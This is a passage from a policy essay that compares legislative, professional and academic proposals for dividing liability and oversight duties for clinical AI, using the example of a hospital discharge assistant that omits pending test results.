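Access to a chatbot is harder to control than access to a drug, which a pharmacy can refuse to hand over. A developer could verify medical licences and offer doctors a separate version with training and logging, and some already sell special products to hospitals, but a doctor who dislikes the conditions can open the public chatbot instead. Nobody can withhold a model like Qwen from people who have already downloaded it. Certification therefore makes more sense for extra capabilities that the public version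 lacks, such as direct access to patients' charts or the ability to send prescriptions.

Rules attached to a task avoid this problem because they apply whichever model the professional used. Such a rule could require a hospital to count the patients it sends home with a pending test that nobody follows up, whether the mistake began with a chatbot, a purpose-built assistant or a tired doctor. These rules would suit a few dangerous tasks whose results become known fairly soon, but not wills or tax advice.

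Of England's two clinical safety standards for health IT, the one for hospitals is probably easier to extend. A hospital that gives its staff a chatbot can assess the risks of its own use even if the developer never intended the chatbot for medicine. It can forbid staff to use the chatbot for discharge decisions, test it on old charts, or limit it to drafting letters. The assessment will be weaker without the developer's account of how the model fails. DCB0129 would require that account from a health IT manufacturer, but a general-purpose developer may not have prepared one for medical use. An ordinary company could do the same kind of assessment, although outside the EU it usually wouldn't have to.

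Moving responsibility to the developer could work where someone turns the model into a narrow product. If a company builds an acne service on a general-purpose model, Utah can hold that company responsible for the prescriptions, and the company can negotiate with the model's developer over other responsibilities. But when a doctor uses a personal phone to ask a public chatbot about a patient, no company has agreed to take responsibility for the advice, and the hospital may not know the doctor asked. The medical board and negligence law are then the remaining ways to hold the doctor accountable.

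## Competing proposals for dividing oversight duties

Before a legislature can use any of these tools on hospital AI, it has to decide who should check it. Lawmakers, doctors' organisations and scholars have proposed at least five answers since 2021. These range from making the doctor responsible for nearly everything to requiring the people who build AI to have their own licences.

### Disclosure in exchange for immunity

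In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act, which would make AI developers explain their products. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals would keep the legal duty to verify an AI system's output and stand behind their advice, according to *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025). A developer that disclosed enough would be immune from civil lawsuits over its product's errors.

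The bill's text, U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), grants the immunity only when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. Such a person has specialised training and a licence or similar authorisation, owes clients a duty of care, and exercises independent judgment when using tools. To qualify, the developer must provide three things:

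- a public model card, which describes the training data, test methods and results, intended uses and limitations
- the public model specification, which includes the system prompt, any guiding document used in training, and the instructions given to people who rate the model's answers
- clear documentation for professionals on the product's known limitations and failure modes

The developer may redact trade secrets from the specification only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must update everything within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and patients could still sue for fraud.

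The disclosure duties are the best argument for the bill, because they would let a hospital learn more than it can now about how its AI tools are set up. Its IT department could read the vendor's prompt and notice, for example, an instruction to keep answers short and no mention of pending tests. Even Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires detailed instructions for use, doesn't make a vendor publish its prompt.

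However, the RISE Act would shield the vendor from most of what a negligence claim would be about. The bill's definition of an error includes a "material omission" that a reasonable developer could have foreseen would cause harm, which covers the missing blood culture. A vendor that discovered its assistant was dropping pending tests could publish the fact within 30 days, leave the fault in place and keep its immunity, unless a court found this reckless. Unlike the learned intermediary rule, the bill would also block claims about bad design.

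Lummis answers, correctly, that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI". A supporter could add that hospitals would read the model cards and refuse to buy products with serious known faults. Large hospitals might do this, but a small clinic is unlikely to have anyone who can interpret a model specification, and its doctors would still bear the liability.

The requirement of independent judgment could cause developers to lose their immunity. If a doctor accepts every recommendation unread, the patient can argue that the doctor did not exercise independent judgment and so was not a learned professional. To keep its immunity, the developer would then have to argue that the doctor had thought carefully about the discharge. Courts might avoid this by reading "independent judgment" as a description of the profession in general.

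The bill gives no duties to the hospital that buys the assistant. A hospital that builds its own would probably count as a developer, because the definition includes anyone who modifies a product or controls its functions. In that role, it could gain immunity by publishing its prompt, but it would still be liable for negligence by doctors it employs. Ordinary companies would be largely unaffected. The manager whose assistant missed a $2 million contract renewal holds no licence, so the vendor would get no immunity and the contract would still determine who pays.

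The RISE Act was supposed to take effect on December 1, 2025, but has made no visible progress. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no co-sponsors and no action since the bill was introduced. In June 2026, PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still listed the bill as before the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

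### The AMA: duty follows control

The American Medical Association wants nearly the opposite result. On October 29, 2026, it published a framework for sharing responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets contract clauses that indemnify vendors. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports its principle that doctors should not have to protect patients from harm by clinical AI when they have little control over how others develop and deploy it.

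Two weeks later the AMA went further. Bettelheim reports that its November policy calls for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harm caused by the product's errors.

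The rule about required tools is the strongest part of the policy. If the hospital removes the old list of results from the discharge screen and tells doctors to use the assistant instead, a doctor who distrusts the assistant can no longer avoid it. The hospital made that choice and gets the benefit, so it should test the assistant first and be accountable for it afterwards. But the hospital could call the assistant optional and schedule so many discharges that nobody could finish without it. A law based on this policy would have to cover workload as well as the written rule.

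The protection for using a tool "as intended" is weaker, because the vendor defines the intended use. If the instructions tell doctors to verify every answer against the chart, the doctor in the discharge case did not use the assistant as intended and gets no protection. If they don't mention checking, the doctor may be protected despite never opening the laboratory page. Vendors would quickly learn to tell doctors to verify answers, as OpenAI already does in the terms for its health-care product.

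The AMA could reply that the law should ignore instructions no doctor can realistically follow. For example, a doctor can look up whether one patient's tests are pending but cannot be expected to know that the laboratory feed is incomplete. This would be a better rule, but it would be close to existing negligence law, so it's unclear how much the new protection would add.

The AMA's policy is riskier for patients than for doctors. A patient who cannot sue the doctor needs a vendor that can pay and a court willing to hold that vendor liable. The insurance requirement helps ensure that vendors can pay, if insurers will cover them, but it doesn't address American courts' reluctance to treat clinical software as a product. If Congress passed the RISE Act and a state protected doctors as the AMA wants, the patient might only be able to claim that the hospital itself had been careless.

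The AMA represents physicians, whom its policy would protect. In a paper on the White House's AI Action Plan, it supported efforts to apportion liability in a way that "limits physician liability for AI errors and performance issues". Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* quotes a panellist, Curtis, who took a different position, saying that physicians using AI should understand that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". Curtis wanted mandatory transparency from developers in return, which is close to the bargain in the RISE Act.

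Other groups' positions match their interests just as closely. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because the systems' opacity makes flaws hard to find. AdvaMed still wants the FDA to keep its current approach and opposes monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

The groups making these proposals have a stake in the outcome, but their arguments can still be right. Hospitals cannot see inside the model, but that doesn't excuse them from examining a laboratory feed they connected themselves. AdvaMed is right that software for drafting appointment letters needs less monitoring than software that recommends discharge. That supports matching the duty to the risk, which the AMA also favours, but not light monitoring of the discharge assistant.

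### Answering together

The legal scholar Benny Chan proposed in 2021 that courts treat the doctor, the hospital and the maker of a clinical AI system as a "common enterprise", liable to the patient as a group. His article, *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems*, argues that existing law makes it too hard for patients to recover damages, because negligence and product liability each depend on finding a particular party at fault.

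This would help the patient with sepsis a lot, because she or he could leave the vendor and the hospital to work out which of them made the mistake, and could collect from the hospital if the vendor went bankrupt.

The idea fits closely related companies better than it fits a doctor and a software vendor, who may never have communicated. American courts have mostly used it against groups of firms that shared owners, offices or money while deceiving consumers. Making the doctor jointly liable for the vendor's prompt would be a more extreme version of the problem Elish described, because the doctor would answer for something they could not influence. Employed doctors would mostly be safe in practice because the hospital pays, but doctors in private practice would not.

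Sharing the cost of injuries can also weaken a party's incentive to prevent them. Suppose the vendor could spend $60,000 a year on a check that would prevent injuries costing $100,000. If it had to pay for all the injuries, it would run the check. If the doctor, the hospital and the vendor split the cost equally, the check would save the vendor only about $33,000, so the vendor would be better off without it.

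Chan's supporters can reasonably reply that the three parties should agree to share the price of the check, since buying it would save them a combined $40,000. The hospital and vendor could do this in their existing contract. This would work best for a hospital large enough to negotiate, and hardly at all for a clinic on standard terms.

Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), legal scholars at Leiden University, instead propose in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* that each party answer in proportion to its own part in the harm. They distinguish this "shared responsibility" from joint responsibility, in which everyone answers regardless of fault. A party's share can rest on what it did wrong, what it could have prevented, or how much it benefited. The hospital might therefore owe something because the assistant saved its doctors time, even if the hospital had not been careless.

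They also define a liability gap more broadly than most writers. A gap exists whenever legal liability does not match moral responsibility, which can happen in four ways:

- nobody is liable
- the wrong party is liable
- several parties are liable but escape by blaming one another
- several legal regimes compete, and each party relies on the one that favours it

By this definition, there is a gap when a doctor pays for a fault in the laboratory feed, even if the patient receives full compensation. Chan's approach would close the first and third kinds of gap but could widen the second.

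The most useful part of the Leiden paper is its distinction between a duty to signal a problem and a duty to solve it. A doctor who notices that the AI assistant left out a lab culture can't rewrite the prompt, but can tell the hospital, which can tell the vendor. If the doctor stays silent and the same omission harms another patient, the doctor would bear a small share of the liability. Most present rules ask the doctor only to correct the answer for the current patient, so the vendor may never learn that its product failed.

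To put this into practice, Custers and colleagues suggest that the law could assume everyone involved is liable unless they prove that they owed no duty of care. That seems too blunt, because in the discharge case the model developer, vendor, hospital and doctor would all need lawyers at once, even those who had done nothing wrong. Custers and colleagues concede that their approach could discourage innovation, would need courts to work out the details and might not close every gap.

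Its comparison with aviation also raises a doubt about joint liability. International treaties let an injured passenger claim from the airline without finding out who made the faulty part. The airline can then sue the party at fault, but Custers and colleagues note that it rarely does, because lawsuits are expensive and can disrupt complicated contracts. A hospital that depends on one vendor for all its patient records has the same reasons not to sue. The patient would be compensated, but the hospital might bear the cost of the vendor's mistakes for years.

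### Licensing the engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025) proposes regulating the engineers who build AI. She argues that they either do not know how to build better systems or work for companies that tell them not to. She would require a licence to build commercial AI products. Engineers would complete standardised training, prove their competence and follow mandatory technical and ethical standards for each field. An engineer who made a basic error in a life-and-death system would be committing malpractice and could lose the right to work.

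Her main example is the rush to build AI for COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds of tools within months, and some built, tested and deployed a tool within four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in training and testing, and concluded that none of the tools was ready for patients, although hospitals were already using some.

The licence is meant to address both causes she identifies. Training would help engineers who don't know better, and engineers under pressure to release a bad product could refuse by pointing to their licence. Ordinary employees have less protection if they refuse, whereas a company that fired a licensed engineer would have to find another willing to take the same risk.

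Standards for a particular field might even help engineers detect the incomplete laboratory feed. They could require engineers to confirm, before releasing software that recommends discharge, that it receives a list of ordered tests. The requirement that lawyers sign their filings is a partial precedent, because it ensures that a court can always find one responsible person.

But a language model can have hundreds of authors, compared with a few for a legal brief. The engineer who trained the model may never have thought about hospitals, and the one who connected it to patient records may have had no influence over the model, so it would be hard to decide whose malpractice caused the missing culture. Licensing also has not stopped lawyers from citing invented cases in court filings. Most US states require a licence to design bridges but exempt many engineers who work for manufacturers, so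 Sharma's proposal would go further than existing practice in older branches of engineering.

A narrower version could avoid some of these problems by licensing only the person who approves a product for sale to hospitals. That person would answer for the finished assistant, even if it ran on a model like Qwen, whose developers a US state could hardly license. But this version would give up much of what Sharma wants, because she hopes to change the culture of everyone who builds AI and move control over design from companies to engineers.

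### The UK's National Commission

Britain has made the most official progress. Its medicines regulator, the MHRA, launched the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The commission's remit included accountability, clinical practice and hospital governance as well as the devices themselves (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, 2026). It reported on September 10, 2026, and the government accepted all 44 recommendations less than four weeks later (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026).

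The Commission's central conclusion was that regulation must become more proportionate, cover a product's whole life and involve the whole health system (MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026)). HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes how manufacturers, health-care providers, professionals and regulators would each have distinct responsibilities under this approach. A contract between a manufacturer and a hospital should state which risk controls each will operate, so that front-line staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

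Several recommendations bear directly on the discharge assistant:

- The health department would give hospitals a toolbox for judging whether they are ready to use a particular product. Hospitals would share their own methods and get access to those of others.
- A promising product could enter use in stages, starting at hospitals that have shown they are ready, with extra controls while they gather evidence.
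- Some software that makers now place in the lowest risk class themselves, without outside review, might need more oversight before use.
- Manufacturers would report on performance more regularly, with clear procedures for reporting that a product was getting worse, and could face fines for breaking the law.
- The Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and staff report problems with medicines and devices, would improve.

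Staged use is especially useful for finding faults that a vendor's own tests cannot reveal. If the first three hospitals to use the assistant had to compare its lists with their laboratory records, one of them might find the incomplete feed before the product reached a hundred others. The University of Cambridge's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) makes a broader case for this approach. It argues that a country can both regulate AI and innovate, because much of the hoped-for innovation cannot happen without trustworthy institutions to evaluate and deploy it.

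The Commission did not settle who pays. Medical Protection, which helps doctors defend themselves against claims and complaints, welcomed the Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink". The term comes from *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that makes much the same argument about medical AI as Elish's "moral crumple zone". Medical Protection agreed with the Commission that professionals should not answer for risks they cannot realistically manage, but was disappointed that the report made no specific recommendation on updating product liability law.

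Medical Protection has an interest here too, since claims against doctors cost it money, but its criticism is sound. Telling a hospital and a vendor to divide the risk controls by contract does not help much if the vendor can dictate the terms, and a patient who wants to sue the vendor still has to use a British statute from 1987. The Commission's only recommendation on redress was that the health department bring organisations together to make sure patients have access to it.

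In the Commission's defence, liability is less urgent in the National Health Service than in the US. A patient injured by an NHS hospital's negligence can claim from a public body, so the individual doctor rarely pays. On the day the report was published, NHS Resolution, which handles these claims in England, issued guidance on how its schemes apply to AI. The unsettled question is mainly whether the public or the vendor ultimately pays. That still matters for safety, because a vendor that never pays has less reason to fix its prompt.

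How the government's acceptance will work in practice is not yet clear. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA would immediately start a new phase of AI Airlock, its testing programme, to study how to monitor devices after hospitals deploy them. The agency promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026. In 2027 it will begin consulting on which products count as AI devices and how to classify them, which was the Commission's first recommendation.

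### Four tests for assigning a duty

The five proposals divide oversight duties differently, but they are based on a small set of reasons, which can be turned into four tests for deciding who should have a duty.

A duty to fix a fault is pointless if the person who has that duty can't find out about the fault. The RISE Act relies on this principle when it makes developers disclose failure modes, as does the Leiden duty to signal.

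Medical Protection wants responsibility to fall on whoever can best control or reduce the risk. Legal scholars call a similar idea the "cheapest cost avoider", from Guido Calabresi's work on accident law. The comparison includes people's time as well as money. If a hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year and its doctors spend one extra minute on each, that takes about 333 hours a year. The vendor could write and test an extra line in the prompt in perhaps a few days, and every hospital that uses the assistant would benefit.

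Two of the proposals address who has the authority to stop the use of AI. In its rule on required tools, the AMA recognises that a doctor cannot fairly be held responsible for software that the hospital won't let them refuse. Sharma's licence is meant to let an engineer stop a release.

**Who can pay?** Chan's common enterprise and the AMA's insurance requirement are both meant to ensure that somebody can compensate the patient.

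The answers change with the cause of the omission.

| Test | The chart shows the culture as pending | The laboratory sends only final results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can know? | The vendor, by testing; the doctor, for one patient | The hospital, by checking the feed; the doctor, for one patient |
| Who can prevent it most cheaply? | The vendor, by changing the prompt or the screen | The hospital, by repairing the feed, or the vendor, by requiring a list of ordered tests |
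| Who can stop use? | The vendor and the hospital | The vendor and the hospital |
| Who can pay? | The hospital, and the vendor if it is insured | The hospital, and the vendor if it is insured |

The doctor appears only in the first row, and only for one patient at a time. A doctor who opens the laboratory page will see that this patient's culture is missing from the summary, but someone has to compare many summaries with many charts to find that the assistant omits one pending test in fifty. A rule that treats both as the same fault will give the doctor a duty that only the hospital or the vendor can perform.

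The tests can also identify different parties. In the first version of the case, the vendor can prevent the omission most cheaply, but a small vendor with no insurance would be the worst party to rely on for compensation. Chan would solve this by letting the patient collect from the hospital. The fourth test also differs in kind from the others, because being able to pay helps a party find a missing culture only where an insurer requires checks before offering cover.

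A prompt that works 95% of the time takes little effort, but it might still be worth having the doctor take a minute with patients who recently had a fever. The test identifies who should act first, and a second party may still have to catch what the first misses.

### Each task in the discharge case

Overseeing the discharge assistant involves at least six tasks. The proposals do not address all of them, so the table shows how each proposal would most naturally apply. The fourth column combines Chan's approach, which mainly concerns payment, with the Leiden paper's more detailed duties.

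| Task | RISE Act | AMA | Chan and Leiden | Sharma | UK Commission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-release testing | Vendor, which publishes the results to earn immunity | Vendor, which discloses performance data | Vendor, but others may share the cost of failure | Licensed engineers | Vendor, then a few hospitals in stages |
| Local validation | Nobody | Hospital, at least if it requires the tool | Hospital and vendor | Nobody | Hospital, with the toolbox |
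| Checking an output | Doctor | Doctor, within the intended use | Doctor | Doctor, under existing rules | Doctor, with the hospital's support |
| Monitoring | Nobody | Vendor, at least for performance data | Anyone in a position to notice | Depends on the profession's standards | Vendor and hospital |
| Reporting | Vendor, publicly, within 30 days | Vendor | Anyone who notices a fault | Engineers, who police one another | Vendor, staff and patients |
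| Withdrawal | Nobody | Hospital, or it pays for continued required use | Whoever has control | Engineers, before release | Regulator, vendor or hospital |

All the proposals expect the vendor or its engineers to test the product before release, and all give the doctor some part in checking the output. Even the AMA does not propose that doctors stop reading the output they act on. The proposals disagree about what consequences a doctor should face for missing an error, and whether the doctor should be liable when the check was unrealistic. Doctors miss planted errors often enough to make this disagreement important, but resolving it would leave the other four tasks unaddressed.

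The proposals differ most clearly on local validation. Under the RISE Act, information goes directly from the developer to the professional, bypassing the hospital. A perfect model card would tell the doctor that the assistant needs a list of ordered tests, but the doctor cannot find out whether the laboratory system sends one. Sharma's proposal has much the same weakness unless the engineers' standards require a check at each site. The UK Commission and the AMA both involve the hospital, but the Commission wants to prepare it to do this validation, while the AMA mainly wants to hold it accountable when it compels doctors to use a tool.

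The proposals also disagree about monitoring. The RISE Act requires a developer to publish any material failure mode it discovers, but does not require it to look for them. A vendor that never checked how its assistant performed in hospitals would therefore have less to disclose than a careful competitor. The Leiden paper makes everyone in a position to notice a fault responsible for noticing it, so the hospital and the vendor may each assume that the other is watching. The Commission's idea of naming each party's controls in the contract is a better answer to this problem, provided that someone consults the contract after it is signed.

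The proposals differ most in practice in what happens after someone finds a fault. Suppose the vendor learns on the first of the month that a new version of the assistant drops pending tests. A hospital that discharges 50 patients a day will send home 1,500 in the next 30 days. If about 40% have a test pending, as in the research on discharged patients, the fault could affect 600 people. Under the RISE Act, the vendor could wait until the thirtieth day to update its documents and would not lose its immunity through the wait by itself, because only harm after the deadline counts. A court could still find the delay reckless.

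Under the Leiden approach, the vendor would have to tell the hospital about the fault, and the hospital would then have to act because it can switch the assistant off. If the hospital had required doctors to use the assistant, the AMA's policy would give it a financial reason to act. The UK's plans would add a regulator that can step in when neither the vendor nor the hospital acts. Sharma's engineers could have refused to release the new version, but her proposal gives them no obvious power over the copies already running on the wards.
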